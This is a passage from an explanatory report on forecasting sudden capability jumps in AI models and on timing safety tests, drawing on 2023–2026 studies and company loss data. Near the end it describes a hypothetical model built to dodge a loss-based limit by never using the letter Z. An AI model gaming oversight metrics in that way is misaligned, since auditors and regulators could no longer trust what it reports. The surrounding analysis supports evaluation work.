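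In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps result from how models are scored. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they found sharp jumps under all-or-nothing scores, such as the share of exactly correct answers, and smooth curves under continuous measures, such as the probability a model assigns to each correct token.

Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model must get all of them right. If errors are independent, the chance of success is the accuracy on one step raised to the 20th power. Raising that accuracy from 0.8 to 0.95 increases the chance of success from about 1 percent to 36 percent. The table assumes that the error rate on each step halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

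| Relative training compute | Accuracy on one step | Success on the 20-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 percent | 0.004 percent |
| 10 | 80 percent | 1.2 percent |
| 100 | 90 percent | 12 percent |
| 1,000 | 95 percent | 36 percent |
| 10,000 | 97.5 percent | 60 percent |

A small test makes the jump look even sharper. With 100 questions, the model in the first row would almost certainly score zero, and the model in the second row would score zero about 31 percent of the time. Accuracy measured on single steps would improve throughout. GPT-3's results fit this pattern, since it needed about 13 times as much compute for four- and five-digit addition and subtraction as for three-digit problems.

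Real errors are rarely independent. If a model makes most of its mistakes on a few hard tasks, its overall success rate rises earlier and less steeply than in the table. A model that can notice and correct its own mistakes also does better than the formula predicts.

Calling the jump an artefact can be misleading, because some tasks are all-or-nothing. A program with one fatal bug fails however good the other lines are, and a cyberattack that needs 20 steps fails if any step does. For these tasks, the relevant measure is the success rate, which does rise steeply. Schaeffer's argument explains the steep rise and suggests what to measure beforehand, but the consequences can still be sudden.

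Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation. On six tasks with apparent jumps, they found that loss on the correct answers improved even among models that scored near chance. They still thought the explanation was incomplete, partly because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, where a model doesn't have to produce a long answer. But multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. If a model's probability for the right option rises from 20 to 29 percent while a wrong option stays at 30, its score does not change.

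### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give the best reply to Schaeffer's argument in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They plotted test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and evaluated them on 12 tests. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, regardless of their size or the amount of text they were trained on, and this held for checkpoints within a run as well as finished models. With a fixed training recipe, the curves for training time and model size therefore match when scores are plotted against loss.

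On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems, each in English and Chinese. On these, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores climbed gradually rather than jumping.

The team rescored the exam questions with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the bend remained. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. It also improved before the threshold, but the model may only have become less overconfident, without learning any answers. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option scores 1.5 on average, while one that gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75.

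*Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested in October 2026. All-or-nothing scoring explains many steep curves, but not the bends that Du and colleagues found or the separate groups of successful and failed runs that Zhao and colleagues saw under a continuous loss. A better measure of performance may also fail to predict when a capability will appear. Wei and colleagues pointed out that a steadily falling loss on a task did not let them predict at what scale the score would start to rise.

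Neither explanation supports the SSWM account. If models had to wait for rare events to acquire the abilities Du and colleagues tested, models with the same loss would often have had different scores. The value of 2.2 is not a general constant, because loss depends on the text used to measure it and on how the model tokenizes that text.

### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the log-perplexity (the loss used in pretraining) of the company's base models, which have completed pretraining but no further training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that AI developers use this number to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token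 that actually came next. If the log-perplexity is L, the geometric mean of those probabilities is e^(−L).

The table combines this conversion with the levels listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI reports or expects |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37 percent | GPT-3.5 |
| about 0.91 | 40 percent | GPT-4 |
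| below 0.8 | above 45 percent | Level already reached |
| about 0.76 | 47 percent | A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51 percent | Further transformative capabilities |

These small differences compound across tokens, as success rates compound across the steps of a task. Over a passage of 100 tokens, lowering log-perplexity from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the actual text about three million times as probable.

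These levels are weaker evidence of thresholds than Du and colleagues' experiments, because OpenAI matched abilities to levels after seeing what the models could do, and the models differed in much more than their loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. Pachocki's expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 is a real forecast, but it would be easier to test if it named the capabilities.

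The loss also began to fall much faster in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed OpenAI's published data for 13 models since GPT-3.5 on behalf of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Two straight lines fitted to the data, excluding an unreleased internal model, meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

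If the new rate continued, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 in about five to six months, compared with around three years at the old rate. Models could therefore start to reach thresholds much closer together in time without any change in how they acquire abilities. For example, if new abilities appeared at every drop of 0.05, the average interval between them would shrink from 27 months to about four months.

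The loss curve looks a little like a plateau followed by a jump. Mowshowitz notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, but fell quickly from GPT-5.3 onward. However, each point is a new model, often with new data and methods, so the curve doesn't imply that a single network was stuck. Thirteen models are also too few to distinguish a lasting change of slope from one or two large improvements spread over several releases.

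There are doubts about the measurement too. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. Training more heavily on code will improve results on such a test without necessarily making the model better at other things, and Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as a possible source of gains. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. He also reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training compute, which would help show how much of the fall came from larger runs.

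### Equal loss, unequal ability

In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing his company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit mainly because it misses the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The table gives figures from Kaplan's reply for four OpenAI models, as reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report.

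| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss hardly moved. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, show the same pattern, with nearly equal losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140. According to oaoage, the slopes of the two companies' curves can be compared directly, but their loss values cannot, because each company measures loss on its own code.

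The o1 and o3 models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, a skill that reinforcement learning strengthens. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says this reasoning does not lower a model's log-perplexity. The flat loss between 2023 and 2025 therefore did not reflect a plateau in ability.

These comparisons do not contradict Du and colleagues, who kept the data and architecture fixed and did not vary later training. A loss threshold that is reliable for one training recipe may not be reliable for another. For example, a forecaster who had noted the loss at which GPT-4o failed a test could not have assumed that o3 would fail it too.

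Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much models improve without a reduction in loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's score on a capability index from its base model's loss and its release date. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent range 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of the progress did not depend on lower loss. The result was similar for code, web text and other writing, which makes the code in OpenAI's test less of a concern. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the most advanced private models.

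Whether a forecaster sees a break in the trend can depend on the test. The research group Epoch AI found that progress accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived, but a straight line fitted best on one of its four measures, which was based on a test called WeirdML V2. This test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

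### Research discoveries as mutations

SSWM might fit better at the level of AI research, with discoveries as the mutations, though this is a conjecture. The population would be the training recipes that AI developers use, and a new method would be a mutation whose advantage is the compute it saves. It would reach fixation when every developer had adopted it. The arrival test looks promising here because gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a given architecture and cannot invent a new one. For example, people had to invent the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017.

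The most useful evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which examines whether algorithms improve smoothly or in bursts. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations from small modern models, one at a time and together, and measured how much more compute the models then needed. They also compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token after another.

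Most innovations saved little, usually less than a factor of two each. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, the team could account for a total gain of about 3,360 times, which breaks down as follows.

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 compute levels | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold | 72 percent |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | 16 percent |
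| All the other changes they included | 2.6-fold | 12 percent |

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress looks more punctuated than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. This is the closest match to SSWM in AI development. But the conclusion depends on a long extrapolation, since the largest models in these experiments had about 29 million parameters. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

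The timing of the gains weakens the match. In the experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The Transformer's advantage therefore grew as developers used more training compute. Because compute budgets for notable models were growing about fourfold a year, a single discovery in 2017 could keep raising efficiency gradually for years.

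For the same reason, a steady rise in measured efficiency doesn't show that discoveries are arriving steadily. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. If developers train ever larger models of this kind without inventing anything new, the efficiency gain grows by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but stays at a factor of two relative to an otherwise similar Transformer.

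Comparing released models directly can also exaggerate the rate of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for later models that match an earlier one's ability with less compute. If a model matched another released a month earlier with a fifth of the compute, carelessly extrapolating that one difference would give a 244-million-fold improvement per year.

Discoveries do poorly on the order and independence tests. Developers can put many published improvements into one model, so useful methods need not compete as mutations do in asexual bacteria. But the methods do interact. Multiplying the separate gains in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the combined innovations produced only about two thirds of the gain expected if they were independent, similar to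 the diminishing returns in Lenski's bacteria.

Selection also works less reliably on ideas that help only in large models. Researchers usually try a method on a small model first. The Transformer's advantage was modest at that scale, and some methods might even make small models worse. Developers could discard such a method before trying it in a large model, just as chance eliminates most beneficial mutations while they are rare.

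Timing is hard to test with only two large discoveries. Release dates provide more data, but they don't show when the discoveries were made. Epoch AI reports that the two longest leads on its capability index were GPT-4's, at about a year, and o1's, at a little over three months. In Epoch AI's table of scores, six models from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro set new records between October 2025 and April 2026, after waits of 61, 42, 23, 56, 28 and 49 days. These waits have a coefficient of variation of 0.35, and six memoryless waits would be this regular only about once in a hundred times. But companies plan their releases, and several of the records fall within the index's margin of error, so the regularity is weak evidence of when researchers had the underlying ideas.

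There is also a theoretical reason to expect future discoveries to depend on when past ones occurred. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) prove that in an idealized search for shorter descriptions of data, expected progress depends exponentially on how recent the last breakthrough was, so someone who has waited a long time should expect less. This agrees with Yin and Wang's finding that long waits tend to follow other long waits, although neither result concerns the large discoveries behind new AI models.

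### What AI does to the supply of discoveries

AI systems now do part of the research that leads to their successors. In the biological formulas, a tenfold increase in the supply of beneficial mutations cuts the average wait to a tenth but doesn't change how long a sweep takes. The following illustration assumes that major discoveries are memoryless and that developers need six months to adopt one.

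| | One discovery every three years | Ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 36 months | 3.6 months |
| Chance of a year with none | 72 percent | 4 percent |
| Average number of new discoveries during one adoption | 0.17 | 1.7 |

When discoveries are rare, researchers usually finish adopting one before the next appears, as the strong-selection weak-mutation (SSWM) picture requires. A tenfold increase in discoveries makes adoptions overlap, so progress is faster and fluctuates less relative to its average rate. If SSWM ever described AI research, automation would tend to end that phase by making discoveries more frequent.

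The assumption that discoveries increase in proportion to attempts could fail if AI systems all try similar ideas or if the easy ones run out. The assumption that one discovery doesn't affect the rate of later ones could also fail, since each discovery could produce a better AI researcher, which would speed up further discoveries. Early luck would then matter more, because a developer that found one method a few months sooner would also find the next ones sooner.

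Evidence about the actual supply of large discoveries is limited. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and development. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Even a clear speed-up could come from quicker refinement of existing methods rather than from more large discoveries. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself does, which measures the effort going into discovery but not the number of discoveries.

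OpenAI's loss curve could help show whether progress came from one isolated discovery or a greater supply of discoveries. One discovery should lower the loss by a step and leave the later slope about the same, unless its advantage grows with compute, as the Transformer's did. A greater supply should make the slope steeper while it lasts. The data since February 2026 look more like a steeper slope, but they cover less than a year. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. If the conjecture about supply is right, such a period should bring many overlapping improvements and few plateaus.

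Compute could still hold discoveries back. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme model in which capability is

C = min(A, T) · T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. If A and T are both 100, C is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because there is too little compute to make use of the better algorithms. If compute then also rises to 1,000, C becomes a million. Without the better algorithms, the same increase in compute would have raised C only to 100,000.

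In this model, unused discoveries resemble standing variation. They accumulate without a visible effect until conditions change, and a jump can then occur without a new idea. The paper notes another possible reason why past algorithms have worked best at large scale. Researchers may have looked for such algorithms because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they might find methods that suit smaller budgets.

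A limit on loss could create a similar stock of unused discoveries. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such a limit but warn that companies would keep improving their algorithms while it was in force. If the limit were relaxed, or if one company broke it, capabilities could quickly catch up to near the original trend. The timing of that jump would depend on a decision by a company or a regulator, and its size would depend on how many improvements had accumulated.

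## What each account implies for forecasting sudden gains

Suppose an AI company has seen five sudden gains in dangerous skills over 20 months and wants to know the chance of another within three months. That chance depends on the process that produced the gains.

### Memoryless waits give only a rate

If the waits are memoryless, the company's records can tell it how often jumps occur but not when the next one is due. Five jumps in 20 months is 0.25 a month, or 0.75 in an average three-month period, so the chance of at least one is

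1 − e^(−0.75) ≈ 53 percent.

Five jumps are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95 percent interval is about 0.08 to 0.58 jumps a month, which puts the forecast anywhere from about 22 to 83 percent. With 100 jumps in 400 months, the range would narrow to between 46 and 60 percent, but the company would still face roughly even odds.

If the rate is constant, the chance of a jump is 53 percent whether the last one was yesterday or long ago. However, a full year without a jump would happen only about 5 percent of the time at this rate, so it would be reason to suspect that the rate had fallen.

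By the same method, a period without jumps is only weak evidence that jumps are rare. If a company has seen no jumps in 20 months, the rate could still be as high as 0.15 a month at the 95 percent confidence level. The chance of a first jump in the next three months could then be as high as 36 percent. A model that has yet to earn its first reward in reinforcement learning may be in this position.

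### Measured growth allows a date

When a jump begins at a saddle point, a forecaster can estimate when it will happen by measuring the quantity that is growing, but the estimate depends heavily on the growth law. Suppose the jump comes when this quantity, x, reaches 1, and x was 0.01 at step 5,000 and 0.02 at step 6,000.

| Growth of x | Steps remaining after step 6,000 | Expected x at step 6,500 |
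|---|---|---|
| Constant speed, as under a steady weak push | 98,000 | 0.025 |
| Exponential, as at an ordinary saddle | 5,600 | 0.028 |
| Proportional to x², as at a flatter saddle | 980 | 0.040 |

A third measurement at step 6,500 would easily identify the flatter saddle, but telling the other two apart would require measurements accurate to within a few percent. Even if growth is known to be exponential, the forecast would range from about 4,300 to 8,200 further steps if each of the first two measurements could be off by 10 percent. Later measurements would narrow that range.

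### Averages and clusters

When many jumps overlap, the average is easy to forecast but individual skills are hard to predict. If 1,000 skills each have an independent 5 percent chance of jumping in a given month, between 37 and 63 of them will jump in about 95 percent of months. A forecaster can extrapolate this average with some confidence, but knows only that any particular skill has a 5 percent chance of jumping that month.

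If jumps come in clusters, a recent one raises the odds of another. A model that seismologists use for aftershocks shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the long-run average is still 0.25 jumps a month, but earlier jumps trigger half of them, after an average delay of two months.

| Recent history | Chance of a jump in the next three months |
|---|---|
| A long quiet period | 31 percent |
| One jump just now, after a long quiet period | 53 percent |
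| Two jumps in quick succession just now | 68 percent |

A jump can also make the next one less likely, if jumps use up a limited supply of easy gains.

AI research itself may produce clusters of gains. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable models do more research, which leads to even more capable models. Davidson notes that extra AI labor has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without compute becoming a bottleneck, but thinks compute could still become one.

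A one-time cluster of improvements could look like Davidson's loop for a while. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw attributes the sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 to such a cluster. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and Greg Brockman, one of its founders, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the accumulated improvements, whereas Davidson's loop would keep progress fast or speed it up further.

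### Bringing an ability out early

Some forecasting methods look for traces of an ability in models that still fail the ordinary test. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models, giving them a short extra round of training on examples of the task. After fine-tuning, weaker models (those with a higher pretraining loss) can do better than chance. With more examples, even weaker models can.

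Snell and colleagues describe a model's score with the formula

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the pretraining loss, E is the loss at which improvement begins, and A and B are constants. They fine-tuned models on different numbers of examples, D, and fitted the curve E = k·(log D)^α + C, where k, α and C are also constants. Extending the curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt predicts when a model will show the ability without fine-tuning.

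They tested the method on four benchmarks, using saved checkpoints of an open model with 3 billion parameters. They then used checkpoints of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to find where the ability actually appeared. All four predictions were within 0.1 nats of that point (nats are the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). By leaving out later checkpoints, they found they could predict the ability from models trained with about a half to a quarter of the compute at which it first appeared. With training compute growing fourfold a year, this gives about six months to a year of warning.

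An error of 0.1 nats can still matter a great deal. The team also predicted that Meta's Llama 2 models would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems 0.15 nats beyond the largest model, equivalent to growing from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. At that rate, 0.1 nats corresponds to nearly a threefold difference in model size. Nobody could check the prediction because Llama 2 had no larger version.

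In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for rare successes with a method called PassUntil. It samples answers to a problem until one or two are correct, up to about 100,000 attempts, and estimates the success rate by dividing successes by attempts. A model that scores zero on an ordinary test may succeed once in 50,000 attempts, and researchers can then track that rate as models grow.

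Hu and colleagues derived a formula for this growth from the scaling law for loss. For a model with N parameters, the success rate is

e^(−c·N^(−α)),

where c and α depend on the task. Suppose one model succeeds 0.001 percent of the time and another, four times as large, succeeds 0.1 percent of the time. The formula predicts 1.6, 8.3 and 22 percent for the next three fourfold increases in size. An ordinary test of 100 questions would probably miss both of the first two rates.

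The team used models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success rate of a model with 2.4 billion. On a programming test, they predicted 5.987 percent, and the actual rate was 5.990 percent. This was the most accurate of four predictions, and the others were off by 1.7, 2.9 and 19 percent. The target model was only 1.6 times as large as the largest model used to make the predictions.

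Some skills improved faster than the formula allows. On five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples, improvement sped up as models got larger, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. They suggest that a model may have two circuits for the same task, and that the better one replaces the less effective one in larger models, though they describe their test of this idea as superficial. If they are right, a forecast from small models would be based on the wrong circuit.

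Both methods work only if the ability is already partly present, like standing variation in a population, so neither would detect an ability that needs something completely new. Zero successes in 100,000 attempts at a problem shows only that the success rate is probably below 0.003 percent. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites evidence that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable. For abilities that only some training runs acquire, a forecast also needs the probability of each outcome, and estimating that requires training with several seeds.

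### Warnings during a training run

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports the most direct test of early warning within a run. Howe trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. The ability to copy repeated sequences, which depends on induction heads, appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The models first formed an attention head that looks at the previous token, and Howe used its appearance as the warning sign.

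The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared. Howe used half the runs to set a 300-step forecast interval, which was correct for all 15 of the other runs. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a median of only 50 steps' notice. The jumps were already fairly regular, so someone who knew the average could have forecast them reasonably well without any internal measurement. The alarm narrowed the range from 1,750 steps to 300.

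Howe also tested for false alarms by training networks that could not gain the ability. There were none in the original language. In a language where attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, the alarm went off in all ten such runs. Also requiring early signs of copying removed these false alarms.

The 975-step lead also varied with the training settings, and halving the learning rate more than doubled it. Across 80 runs with different settings, the alarm typically came about 84 percent of the way to the jump, and this fraction stayed fairly constant. A forecaster can therefore multiply the alarm time by about 1.19 to estimate when the ability will appear. This rule worked in all five runs of a new test with a different learning rate.

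The method would be hard to use on frontier models. Researchers know which circuit precedes copying, but not which circuits precede most dangerous abilities. Companies also usually train only one frontier model with given settings, so they lack similar runs for calibrating an alarm. Howe suggests training models that cannot acquire the ability, which would at least reveal false alarms.

*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) uses a formula to forecast the same ability. It sets one constant using five Pythia models and then predicts the timing in six others. The median error was 5 percent, and all six predictions were within 25 percent. This was a fairly easy test, because five of the six models were versions of Pythia trained on data with duplicates removed, and Howe found that five Pythia training runs, including runs with and without duplicates in the data, all gained the ability at about 2.1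 billion tokens.

Other abilities may be less regular. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that abilities appear abruptly and that the timing varies with the starting parameters. Larger models acquire them earlier and more often. Copying learned attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint can produce an ability it lacked, which helps explain the jump. This method is of limited use for forecasting because the patterns have to come from a model that has already learned them.

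The loss history can give good warning of loss spikes, which are a different kind of event from sudden gains. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, studied these spikes in transformers learning modular addition. One of their rules raises an alarm when the loss fluctuates unusually little from step to step compared with its overall variation. It warned of all 23 spikes in the test runs, up to 500 steps ahead, while a more complex rule caught 22.

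Loss spikes are sharp rises in the loss, not capability gains, so predicting them successfully does not show that the loss history can predict new skills. Both rules also raised 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 steps. Over 16 test runs of 8,000 steps each, there could have been about as many false alarms as spikes.

### How forecasters have done

Forecasts in recent years have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and Todd estimates that developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

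| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd: 32 percent by the end of 2026 | 40 percent by the end of 2025, 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23 percent by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
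| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters on the first two questions, so the typical forecaster's errors were even larger than his. But most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

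These misses are correlated. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. A single mistake about the trend can make a forecaster wrong on mathematics, programming and task length, much as one missing prerequisite can delay several skills. Todd also misread percentages. Going from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark represents about as much progress as going from 10 to 20 percent.

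Detecting a change in the trend takes time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* places models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale and proposes using it to detect accelerations. Suppose an index on this scale has been rising by 15 points a year, then starts rising by 30. A new model appears every two months, and scores typically fall about 3 points above or below the trend. After four months, the evidence for a change is only about 1.9 standard errors. After six months it is 3.1, provided the forecaster knows the old trend exactly and when the change might have begun.

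The delay was longer in practice for METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR first estimated a doubling time of seven months and mentioned, from only six models, that progress might have sped up in 2024. Later data confirmed the speedup, with a doubling time of about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year instead of 3.3-fold.

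The cause is even harder to identify because, as Epoch AI notes, models began to produce long chains of reasoning, use more compute when answering and receive more reinforcement learning within the same few months. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a discussion thread that continued into 2026, nostalgebraist argues that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor of about two in late 2025. If both companies went through the same change at different times, the second acceleration was more predictable than the first and is weaker evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

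### How often to test a model

A safety test gives useful warning only if it is run after the first detectable sign of an ability and before the ability itself appears. Some early company frameworks timed tests by effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, for example, called for tests after every fourfold increase and every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from the same year, called for tests after every twofold increase. Both companies have since revised these policies.

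The table compares them with the warning times Snell and colleagues found. It assumes that the company fine-tunes the model at every test and that the ability is equally likely to appear at any point on a logarithmic scale between tests.

| Benchmark | Compute at which the ability appears, relative to the earliest warning | Chance of a warning with twofold intervals | Chance of a warning with fourfold intervals |
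|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 times | 100 percent | 98 percent |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times | 100 percent | 60 percent |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times | 93 percent | 46 percent |

Twofold intervals would therefore have been adequate for most of these abilities, but fourfold intervals would often have missed the warning for two of them. Tests that only prompt the model would usually have given no warning.

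Howe's alarm would need much more frequent tests. It typically comes when 84 percent of the training before the jump is complete, so a test after every fourfold increase in training steps would catch it only about 12 percent of the time. Catching it reliably would require each test to come after at most about 19 percent more training than the last, which means about 14 tests between step 10,000 and step 100,000. The number of steps between tests can grow as training continues, because later jumps have longer warning periods.

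If jumps are memoryless and occur at a constant rate, no testing schedule gives advance warning, and evenly spaced tests are the best way to find jumps soon after they happen. At 0.25 jumps a month, testing every three months would find a jump about six weeks late on average, and each test would have a 53 percent chance that at least one jump had occurred since the previous test. Keeping that chance below 5 percent would require a test about every six days. Fixed intervals are adequate here only if the company can safely tolerate the delay.

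Testing at fixed intervals also suits averages over many overlapping jumps, since those averages change smoothly, but it works poorly when jumps cluster. In the aftershock example, the chance of a jump within three months was 31 percent after a long quiet period and 68 percent after two recent jumps, so a company should test more often after finding a jump. It should also test after major changes in training methods, or after lifting a restriction that has let unused improvements accumulate.

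The calendar can be a poor guide to when to test models if the pace of progress changes. At the rate Cotra and Denain estimate for OpenAI since February 2026, pretraining loss falls as much in three months as it previously did in 21. But a schedule based only on pretraining loss would miss gains from reinforcement learning. It is safer to test whenever any one of several limits is reached, such as a set amount of time, compute, loss reduction or further training.

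These measures can diverge even among one company's models. The Swedish news site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), describes a METR research note reporting that the loss of OpenAI's models departed from its earlier trend, while two capability indexes stayed on theirs. METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how well models use additional output tokens. Until researchers understand the gap better, a sudden change in loss justifies more testing but is not enough to predict a jump in capability.

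### What outsiders can see

Forecasters outside the company training a model can't see the checkpoints, attention patterns or hidden measures that could show when a jump will come. This is a strong objection to relying on early warning for public decisions. A regulator who sees only finished models can be as surprised by a jump that grew steadily inside the network for months as by a memoryless one.

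Outside evaluators with privileged access may be unable to share what they learn. Anthropic, for example, redacted much of METR's evidence about its research. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew METR's public graph of Anthropic's progress and found that a large one-time jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fitted the points quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but the public data were not enough to determine how much of the gain came from a jump and how much from faster progress afterwards. The difference affects forecasts because only the steeper slope would continue to add to future gains.

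Companies have begun to publish more loss figures. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's figures help competitors but considers shared safety measures more urgent, and Kaplan responded by sharing Anthropic's figures. Mowshowitz points out that the figures are useful even if they can't be compared between companies, because what matters most at first is how loss changes from one model to the next within a company. That is enough to extrapolate a trend and notice when it breaks, but not to predict when a particular skill will appear.

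Published figures also need checking if they are to trigger tests or limits. Larsen and colleagues describe a hypothetical, very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its measured loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z. This trick would be easy to catch, but they expect subtler ones. They recommend auditors who can inspect the data and algorithms, and perhaps train a model further to bring out hidden abilities.

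Outsiders can use some of the forecasting methods. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, and some projects publish checkpoints from throughout a training run. But the best open models are some months behind the frontier, so a warning from one may come after a private model already has the ability. Massive sampling works with any model that outsiders can query enough times. If the success rate is one in 100,000, a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success requires about 300,000 attempts, which would cost $3,000 at one cent each. This is affordable for a short question that a program can grade, but not for a task that takes a model hours.
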